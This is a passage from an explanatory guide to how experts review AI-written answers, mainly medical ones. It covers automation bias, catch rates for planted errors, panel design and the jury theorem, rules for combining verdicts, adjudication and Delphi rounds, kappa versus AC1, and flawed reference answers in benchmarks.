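| The physician was wrong and the AI was right | 17 of 50 switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer |
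| The physician was right and the AI was wrong | 23 of 25 kept the right answer | 8 of 23 kept the right answer |

Physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. If they respond to a traffic light the same way, a green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light. A red light on a right answer could also do harm, because physicians left 33 of their 50 errors uncorrected when the citations seemed unhelpful.

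These numbers are small, and they don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch. A physician who was unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. But the risk is serious enough to affect how a reviewer handles sources. Chanda and colleagues report that the physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that supported a claim from those that were only relevant to it. It is therefore safer to ask the reviewer to copy out the sentence that establishes the claim than to ask her whether the source supports it.

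### How many errors reviewers catch

Dong and colleagues also planted errors and counted how many their raters noticed. The 12 raters scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. An error counted as caught if a rater's agreement with it was 1 or 2 out of 5.

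The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Lay readers in the GPT-3 experiment rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy medical answers, though that was a very different task.

At these rates, if 20% of the answers a reviewer checks are wrong, about 13% of the answers she accepts would still be wrong. About half of the answers she flags would be correct.

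The 44% may be too high for specialist answers, because Dong and colleagues left out errors that raters could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. Nobody caught the DNA mistake, which was an error of that kind. But video quality is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the missed errors may have been scores that a rater found reasonable.

The raters rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score, so they often noticed a bad AI score without revising their own. A rater who gave the pacing a 4 and then sees a false AI score of 1 is right to keep her 4, but her final score doesn't show whether she noticed the error. The form should ask separately whether the AI's answer is right and what the reviewer's own answer is.

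Flagging an error should also take no more work than approving the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

### A procedure for one reviewer

These results suggest a procedure with four steps, not all of which have the same evidence behind them:

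| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Record your own answer before you see the AI's. | Tested, with mixed results |
| 2. Review the answer without knowing who or what wrote it. | Partly tested |
| 3. Judge each claim separately, then look for omissions. | Mostly inferred |
| 4. Include planted errors and count how many you catch. | Tested as a way to measure reviewers, but not as a way to improve them |

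Someone other than the reviewer has to prepare the material for steps 2 and 4.

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which measures such as making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed.

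Everett and colleagues tested whether 70 US clinicians did better when they saw an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

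That seems to be weak evidence against answering first, because the AI alone scored close to 90%, so following it usually helped. The trial also measured the quality of the clinicians' answers rather than how many of the AI's errors they caught, which is what matters in a review.

The clinicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The reviewer should therefore also avoid showing her answer to the AI.

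Reviewers who record their own answer first can still be swayed by wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

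For numerical answers, a simple formula shows how far the AI moved the reviewer. If *I* is her initial estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* her final one, the weight she gave the advice is

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If she starts at 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50%, *w* is 0.5. A high *w* is fine when the AI is right. If her average *w* is just as high when the AI is wrong, she isn't telling good advice from bad.

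A variation is to show the AI's answer only when it contradicts the reviewer's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who worked this way kept 84% of their correct decisions when wrong advice contradicted them, but they also kept 41% of their wrong decisions when the advice was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

**Hiding the origin.** Physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study graded AI answers more harshly when they knew where the answers came from, while people who like AI may be too lenient. Hiding the origin should reduce both problems. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the US trial, shows that this is practical, since its graders scored answers from clinicians and the AI without knowing which was which.

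But hiding an answer's origin doesn't make a wrong answer less persuasive. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. The reviewer might also check references more carefully if she knew that a model had written them. One solution is to reveal the origin after she has recorded her verdict and let her add to that verdict.

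If the reviewer judges each claim in the aspirin answer separately, her verdicts show which claims she doubted and which she felt unable to judge. A single verdict on the whole answer could hide this. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which splitting data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped users verify it, but none of the trials described here compared claim-by-claim review with a single verdict. The reviewer still has to compare the whole answer with her own at the end to find omissions, such as bleeding.

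**Planting errors.** Suppose a colleague plants ten errors in a long AI report, and the reviewer finds five of them along with four real errors. Her catch rate *c* is 50%. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the report originally contained about 4/*c*, or eight, real errors, so about four remain.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose the planted errors are glaring and the expert catches 55% of them, while the real errors are subtle and she catches only 29%, as in Dong and colleagues' results for large and small errors. If she finds four real errors, the estimated total will be about seven, when the true number is about 14. The best errors to plant are mistakes that a model has made on similar questions, including omissions.

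A small test gives only a rough catch rate. A reviewer who finds nine of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 45%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 66%. Combining the results of several reviews narrows the range. The colleague should also count how many sound claims the reviewer flags, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by flagging everything.

It is fair to tell reviewers that some answers will contain planted errors, although this may make them more careful than usual and raise the measured rate. The colleague must keep a list of the changes and reverse them all before anyone uses the report.

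## Setting up a panel of expert reviewers

One careful reviewer can miss more than half of the errors in a set of AI answers. In an expert panel, two or more qualified people judge the same answer, at first independently. A panel can catch many of the errors that one person would miss. How many it catches depends on whether its members notice different errors and on what happens when only one of them objects.

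Suppose a clinic wants to publish AI-written answers to patients' common questions, including the one about daily aspirin, and asks a panel to check them first.

### Who sits on the panel

The clinic could ask three cardiologists. Most research panels also draw their reviewers from a single specialty. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people rated AI answers about health. In 51 of them, every reviewer was a clinician from the same specialty. Only five combined clinicians from several specialties, and nine combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students.

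The clinic should decide what it wants to know about each answer and then find people who can judge that. Three cardiologists would know the aspirin trials well, but they would probably overlook the same things. A pharmacist knows which other medicines make bleeding more likely, and a family doctor sees many healthy 70-year-olds who have never had a heart attack. A patient can't judge the dose, but she can tell the panel that she doesn't know what "secondary prevention" means. Yang and colleagues criticise studies that gave reviewers the wrong questions, such as asking clinicians to rate how easy an answer was to understand.

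### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for a larger panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, when one option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its two conditions:

- Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half.
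- The voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Under these conditions, a larger group with an odd number of voters is more likely to be right, and its majority approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such reviewers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If each reviewer is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single reviewer. For example, three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right only 35% of the time.

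Real reviewers seldom meet the independence condition, even if they never speak to each other. According to the encyclopedia, this may be because they read the same misleading evidence, use the same methods, or work in the same noisy room. A secret ballot keeps reviewers' votes from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove these shared influences.

Shared influences also limit how accurate a large panel can be. If reviewers are right 80% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on the one question in ten where the best-known evidence is misleading, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. A huge panel would be right about 90% of the time, because it would get almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem that doesn't need Condorcet's independence condition, and similarly conclude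 that large groups make mistakes, but fewer than small groups.

### How much each extra reviewer adds

When a panel averages numerical ratings, a formula shows how much shared errors cost. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. Averaging *k* ratings reduces the variance of the error to [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k* times that of one reviewer. For *n* independent reviewers, the variance would fall to 1/*n*. Setting these equal shows that *k* reviewers are worth

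*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. Five reviewers with *r* = 0.5 are therefore worth 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Reviewers | Worth at *r* = 0.2 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Any number | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |

Three reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth more than any number of reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5. The clinic would therefore gain more from replacing two of its three cardiologists with less correlated reviewers than from hiring seven more cardiologists.

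The formula assumes that every pair of reviewers has about the same correlation. It also doesn't account for a bias that is the same on every answer. If all the reviewers are one point too generous every time, their average will be one point too high however many there are, and *r* won't reveal it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers counted as wrong if they differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where models with the same individual error rates made their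 mistakes independently. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although some of those sentence pairs were ambiguous and the human majority may not have been right.

Human panels seem to do better. Across three sets of sentence pairs, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the annotators were crowd workers rather than experts, and the comparison favours them because their majority answer was counted as correct even when most of them had made the same mistake. Experts who trained together might have much more correlated errors.

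The clinic should therefore choose reviewers with different training, but different job titles don't guarantee different mistakes. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated between AI models from the same developer than between models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies.

A better test is to give possible reviewers the same 20 planted errors and compare which ones each finds. Suppose the cardiologist finds 10. A second cardiologist finds 12, but the first also found 9 of those, so the second adds only 3. A pharmacist finds only 6, but 5 of them are new. The pharmacist would add more to the panel than the second cardiologist, despite finding fewer errors overall. With only 20 errors, a difference of two could easily be chance, so the clinic should repeat the test before it turns anyone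 away.

Of the 68 studies for which Yang and colleagues' review gives a panel size, 22 had one or two reviewers, 25 had three to five and 21 had six or more. *RoPoLL (2026)* found that the gains from adding AI judges levelled off at about three, with average correlations between judges of 0.49 to 0.71. Three reviewers with different training are a reasonable start for the clinic too, although nobody has shown that three is the best number for human experts.

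### What the reviewers see

Each panel member needs the same material as a single reviewer, and it again helps to hide where each answer came from. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote each one, and saw the cases in random order. Three of the four researchers work for John Snow Labs, which made two of the three models compared, so the study's design is a better guide than its results.

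However, a shared folder of sources can undermine a panel. If the clinic gives everyone an aspirin guideline from before 2022, a cardiologist, a pharmacist and a family doctor may all approve the same outdated advice. It is safer for each member to search independently for the current guideline before opening the folder.

### Whole answers or single sentences

A panel can rate an answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025; earlier called *LongQAEval*) compared the two methods using 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, making 300 question-answer pairs. Six physicians worked in two groups of three. Each group took 50 of the questions, and all three members judged every answer to them.

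They rated whether the answer was correct, whether it was relevant to the question and whether it communicated the risks. For the sentence-by-sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted at a time, up to a random six per answer. Agreement between them, measured by a form of kappa (which subtracts the agreement expected by chance), depended heavily on what they were rating:

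| What the physicians rated | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings. It makes sense that the physicians agreed more on correctness than on relevance, because a reviewer can often judge whether a sentence is true without the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on what the other sentences cover. The higher agreement doesn't prove that they caught more errors, though. They rated nearly all the sentences correct, and three reviewers who approve every sentence will agree perfectly even if they miss errors.

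The method also changed which answers looked best. When reviewers rated whole answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' own answers scored 0.78 and GPT-4's scored 0.92. When they rated each sentence separately, the physicians' answers scored 0.99 and GPT-4's scored 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suggest that the reviewers mistook length for quality, since the physicians wrote shorter answers. The reviewers may also have marked some short answers down for leaving out something important, which they would not see when rating one sentence at a time.

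Rating every sentence took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and those ratings correlated at more than 0.8 with ratings of all six. Rating three sentences is sensible for a researcher comparing two models over hundreds of answers, but not for a clinic about to publish a particular answer, because if one of eight sentences is wrong, a random three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

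The clinic's panel should therefore rate the correctness of every sentence, or better, every claim, and judge relevance on the whole answer. That won't be enough for risks, because the physicians hardly agreed about them under either method. Bologna and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to imagine what an answer should have contained, and they propose testing checklists of risks as one remedy. For the aspirin answer, "Does it mention serious bleeding?" would be much easier to answer consistently than "Does it communicate the risks?" Yang and colleagues found that only one of 71 studies rated whether answers gave suitable warnings.

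### The scale and the first ratings

Many panels use a five-point scale, but reviewers often have trouble telling neighbouring points apart. Bologna and colleagues collected ratings on five points and then merged them into three, because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but no information. They also ran two pilot studies and gave the physicians a codebook with definitions and examples. A pilot is worth running because it shows whether two reviewers mean the same thing by "partially correct" before their ratings count.

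A scale is easier to apply when its points describe consequences. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a BMJ Open study in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues used such a scale. They asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. For each topic, two experts in the field rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They rated an answer "problematic" if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

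The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. These figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study took place in February 2025, and the versions tested included ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*), which were already old. The questions were also meant to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which BMJ Group notes may have overstated the problem.

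A three-point scale would be enough for the clinic: "publish", "correct first" and "do not publish". Each member should record a rating and a reason before hearing anyone else's. The experts in the BMJ Open study also rated the answers independently, according to beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time but two of them follow whoever speaks first, the panel is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer.

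### Combining the verdicts

If each member either flags an answer as wrong or passes it, the panel needs a rule for combining the three verdicts. The choice of rule can matter more than the number of members. The figures below assume that each reviewer catches 44% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, as the raters of teaching videos did when tested with planted errors. They also assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The last column assumes that 20% of the answers are wrong.

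| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accepted answers that are still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 44% | 10% | 13% |
| Any of three flags it | 82% | 27% | 6% |
| At least two of three flag it | 41% | 3% | 13% |
| All three flag it | 9% | 0.1% | 19% |

A wrong answer gets past the "any of three" rule only if all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.56³, or about 18%. Under the majority rule, two reviewers have to notice the same error. Because each reviewer misses most errors, a majority of three catches slightly fewer than one person would. Adding reviewers lowers the share further. A majority of five catches 39% of the errors, and a majority of 101 would catch about 11%.

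This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, even though these reviewers are right about 81% of the time overall. They reach that figure mostly by passing correct answers. A version of the theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires each judge in a trial to be right more than half the time when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent. Reviewers who catch only 44% of wrong answers fail the equivalent test on those answers, however well they do on correct ones.

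The majority rule reduces false alarms from 10% to 3%. It suits a university panel deciding whether to accuse a student of inventing sources, because a false alarm could do serious harm. At the clinic, a false alarm takes a few minutes to recheck, while a missed error could put a patient in hospital, so one flag should be enough to hold an answer back.

Averaging scores can hide an objection in the same way. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety (2026)*, ten geriatricians rated 50 answers from ChatGPT 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The median of the average scores for accuracy was 4.32. If nine of the ten had given an answer 5 and the tenth had given it 1 after spotting a dangerous drug interaction, its average would have been 4.6, above that median. The panel should look at the lowest score as well as the average. The study reports "perceived accuracy" because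 the geriatricians rated how correct the answers seemed to them and didn't check them against guidelines.

Panels of two also need a rule for combining their verdicts, because they have no majority when they disagree. Suppose two experts each call half of a chatbot's answers problematic, and their verdicts match on 80% of all the answers. If one objection is enough, 60% of the answers count as problematic, but if both experts have to object, only 40% do. A study with two raters should therefore report its rule along with its headline figure.

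### Errors that nobody on the panel can see

The 82% for "any of three" assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. All 12 raters of the cell division video accepted its mistake about when a cell copies its DNA. If each had an independent 44% chance of noticing the mistake, all 12 would miss it only about once in 1,000 times. They almost certainly all missed it because they lacked the same piece of knowledge.

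Shared blind spots like this can cancel most of the benefit of a panel. Suppose half of the errors are invisible to everyone on it, and each reviewer catches 88% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 44% of all errors, so testing them individually would not reveal the problem. But "any of three" now catches only 50% of the errors instead of 82%, and if the reviewers' false alarms remain independent, it still flags 27% of the right answers. A fourth reviewer with the same training would catch almost no additional errors and would add false alarms. Adding a reviewer who could see even a third of the hidden errors would raise the catch rate to about 66%.

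### Settling disagreements

Adjudication is a set procedure for settling disagreements between reviewers, either by discussion or by asking a further reviewer. It matters most when one member flags an answer and the others pass it. At the rates used above, and if reviewers make mistakes independently, this would happen with about 277 of 1,000 answers if 200 of the 1,000 were wrong. About 83 of the 277 would be wrong and 194 correct. Outvoting the lone objector would let the 83 wrong answers through, and always accepting the objection would hold back the 194 correct ones.

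The clinic could reject answers with two or three flags and send those with only one to an adjudicator. If she decides 80% of these cases correctly, whether the answer is right or wrong, the panel catches 74% of all errors with 8% false alarms. That is nearly as many errors as "any of three" catches, with less than a third of the false alarms. The 80% is an assumption, but an adjudicator has an easier job than the first reviewers because she knows which claim to examine. She should see the disputed claim and the reasons on both sides, but not the reviewers' names or the number of votes, which would tempt her to side with the majority.

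Discussion is cheaper because it needs no additional reviewer. It helps most when the member who is right can show the others evidence they can check. If only the pharmacist objects to the aspirin answer and she produces the current guideline, the others can read it and change their minds. Discussion can also remove false alarms, for example when the cardiologist shows that the pharmacist has misread a dose.

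Discussion spreads an error when something other than evidence persuades members. If a senior cardiologist says he has prescribed aspirin for 30 years without trouble, the pharmacist may withdraw a sound objection. The verdict then looks unanimous, and readers can't tell that one member had found the problem. Having the most junior member speak first and holding a private vote after the discussion both make this less likely.

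The Delphi method keeps the exchange of reasons but removes the meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts, and medical groups now often use versions of it to write guidelines. It works in rounds:

1. Each member answers the question privately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, without names.
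3. Each member answers again, privately, and may keep or change the first answer.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, or for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

Suppose the clinic asks five experts how many serious bleeds daily aspirin would cause each year among 1,000 people like the woman who asked about it. They answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9. The median is 2, but the 9 pulls the mean up to 3.4. If the expert who answered 9 used figures for people with stomach ulcers, she will probably lower her estimate once she reads the others' reasons. If she knows of a newer trial that the others have missed, they should raise theirs.

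If the facilitator sends out only the median, neither of these things can happen. The expert who answered 9 will see that she is far from the rest and may move towards 2, whether she was right or wrong. The five estimates will be closer together but won't reflect any new evidence. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to senior experts but not the pressure to agree with the majority, so the facilitator has to send out the experts' reasons along with the estimates.

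The facilitator should also keep the first-round answers. They show what each expert thought before seeing the others' answers, so a later reader can check whether an expert dropped an objection that nobody had answered.

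## Interpreting agreement and disagreement on a panel

Suppose two members of the clinic's panel review the same 100 answers. Each flags five, and their verdicts match on 92. Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will match on most answers even if they never notice the same error, so statisticians compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

### Kappa and AC1

These are the two reviewers' verdicts:

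| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 1 | 4 |
| First reviewer passes | 4 | 91 |

Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two people, is

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each flagged 5% of answers at random, both would flag an answer 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so chance agreement is 90.5%. If their observed agreement is 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

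AC1, a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of answers that the reviewers flag. Here the estimate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.91.

The two results differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about chance agreement. Kappa compares the reviewers with two people who guess every time. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess only on some answers, and that when nearly all the verdicts are the same, few of them can be guesses.

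*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls a low kappa with high raw agreement a paradox and suggests AC1 as an alternative. For the clinic, though, the low kappa is the more useful warning, because its reviewers flagged nine answers between them and agreed on only one of them. If they had agreed on none, their verdicts would still match on 90 answers and AC1 would still be 0.89, but kappa would fall to −0.05.

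But kappa is unstable when flags are rare. If both reviewers had flagged two of the same answers instead of one, and each had still flagged five in all, kappa would have more than doubled, to 0.37.

The four counts in the table are the best thing to report, because a reader can calculate either measure from them. With three or more reviewers, the clinic can report how many answers each person flagged and how many answers got no flags, one flag, two flags and so on. If there is only room for summary figures, the clinic can report raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, because they are much harder to misread than any one of them alone.

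Verbal labels can also cause confusion. Landis and Koch's popular scale labels a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives an example in which two raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The same ratings would count as moderate or substantial depending on the measure. The radiology review warns against using the scale for AC1.

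### How the task affects agreement

Two panels of medical specialists got very different results. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug, Burger and colleagues, 2026) had eight intensive-care specialists write 200 clinical questions. Meditron-3, an open medical model, answered each question twice, and the specialists voted for the answer they preferred. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.30, and their AC1 was 0.36. If the vote had only two options, two specialists picked the same answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half by chance.

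In *MTBBench* (2025), a test of AI models on cancer cases, ten oncology experts rated 45 of the questions as "good as is", in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.79 and AC1 was 0.91, and pairs of experts gave the same rating 94% of the time.

The oncologists may have agreed more because of the task they were given, so these figures don't show that they were better reviewers. They rated questions that had already been checked several times, so most were probably fine. The reported agreement implies that roughly four in five ratings were the same, presumably "good as is". The intensive-care specialists had to choose between two answers from the same model. Those answers may often have been about equally good, in which case a split vote is reasonable.

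A fairer comparison would give the same people two tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten physicians, who all rated AI answers to the same 200 exam-style questions. They judged whether each answer was correct and how difficult the question was. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for correctness and only 0.21 for difficulty. Alpha is much like kappa but allows for missing ratings. The physicians had written criteria and a reference answer for judging correctness, but relied on their own impressions for difficulty.

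The reference answer probably helped them agree. It would have helped them agree just as well if it had been wrong.

Agreement may also depend on the quality of the answers. In the intensive-care study, answers scored higher on all ten qualities when the specialists agreed on which was better. Klug and colleagues also found that specialists disagreed more about answers that followed medical guidelines less closely (a correlation of −0.43). Perhaps poor answers are hard to choose between, or questions that no guideline settles are hard for both the model and the specialists. Either way, a split vote is a good reason to look at an answer again.

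### Why reviewers disagree

A kappa of 0.30 doesn't show why the reviewers disagreed, and the remedy depends on the cause. The clinic can usually find the cause by comparing the reasons reviewers wrote alongside their first ratings.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A reviewer changes her mind as soon as she rereads the passage | Correct the rating and record the change |
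| A vague rubric | Reviewers agree on the facts but choose different ratings | Reword the item, add an example and collect new ratings |
| Missing facts about the case | Reviewers picture different patients | Supply the facts, or judge whether the answer should have asked for them |
| Different specialist knowledge | One reviewer knows something the others don't | Ask her for evidence, and let the others withdraw their ratings |
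| A divided field | Both sides know the evidence and still disagree | Report both positions |

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of several of these causes from a study in South African hospitals. Panels of two doctors and a set of AI models rated how safe it would be to treat patients based on various diagnoses. One panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, which was in fact on the list. Both doctors had agreed on the score, so discussion hadn't caught the mistake.

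In another case, the panel thought a stroke diagnosis was risky because doctors manage strokes differently in younger patients. The AI models, which hadn't been given the patient's age, rated it much safer. In a third, the panel worried about errors in the initial list of possible diagnoses, while the models focused on the final diagnosis, which was correct. The models' instructions didn't specify how much each part should count.

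In HealthBench, an OpenAI test, physicians judge whether AI answers to health questions meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) estimated that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended mostly on the particular case, though it presumably also includes careless errors. Replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one would therefore do little to reduce disagreement on a panel like this.

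Missing information was one of the few case features that clearly affected disagreement, raising its odds by a factor of 2.55. If physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of cases, that would raise the figure to about 39%. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty had practically no effect, perhaps because physicians who know that a question is open agree that an answer should admit it. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

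Letting reviewers abstain when they lack the specialist knowledge to judge an answer keeps their guesses from looking like real disagreement. In the German study, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

Of the causes of disagreement on a panel, a divided field is the easiest to hide by accident, because averaging the ratings conceals it. Suppose six cardiologists rate a sentence recommending a treatment on a scale from 1 to 5. Three give it a 5 because they find the trials convincing, and three give it a 1 because they think the harms outweigh the benefits. The average is 3, but it would also be 3 if all six had given a 3 because they found the evidence weak, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the panel was split.

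An extra reviewer doesn't help here either. A seventh cardiologist would turn a 3–3 split into a 4–3 majority, but the result would depend on which cardiologist the clinic happened to ask. In the German study, two physicians rated most of the answers, and another physician stepped in when there was no majority. This settled 2,537 of 2,770 unresolved answers, or 92%. But with only two possible verdicts, a third vote always breaks a tie between two people, whether they split over a slip or a real dispute, so the 92% isn't evidence that the settled verdicts were right.

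If the field is divided, the clinic should publish the spread of ratings and the reasons on each side. It should hold the AI answer to the same standard, because an answer that presents one side's view as settled is misleading even if half the panel agrees with it.

### Errors in the experts' own answers

A unanimous panel can also be wrong, especially if its members share a gap in their knowledge. Tests of AI models provide good examples, because experts write the reference answers and many models attempt the same questions.

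Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) collected 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering from 22 research groups for *BioEVAL*. Each question passed a review by experts in the group that wrote it, then a central check. The researchers later gave experts from other groups 40 questions that had been either easiest or hardest for the models tested, without revealing which were which. These experts flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal.

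The share of flawed questions in the full set is probably lower, because those 40 were extreme cases, and some of the 21 may have been unclear rather than wrong. But this audit didn't cover the other 340 questions, so some of them may be flawed too.

In physics, some of a model's apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the experts' solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution matched the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

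Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of corrected solutions. They describe rechecking the solutions where the model and the expert disagreed, so an error that both had made could have gone unnoticed. Such shared errors are less likely here than on a multiple-choice test because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. But some experts had used AI tools on their solutions, so their answers and the model's weren't always fully independent.

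When a strong model disagrees with a reference answer, a panel should check both. Ideally, someone who has seen neither solution should work through the problem again, because someone who has only the official solution may repeat its mistake.

Checking every reference answer this way would take too long for a test with thousands of questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns in many models' responses to decide which reference answers to check. Suppose ten models take a test, and on one question the five with the highest total scores are all marked wrong while the other five are marked right. The question may be unusual, but a wrong reference answer is more likely.

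The method assumes that the test measures a single ability. If *θ* is a model's ability and *z* is a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *z*)).

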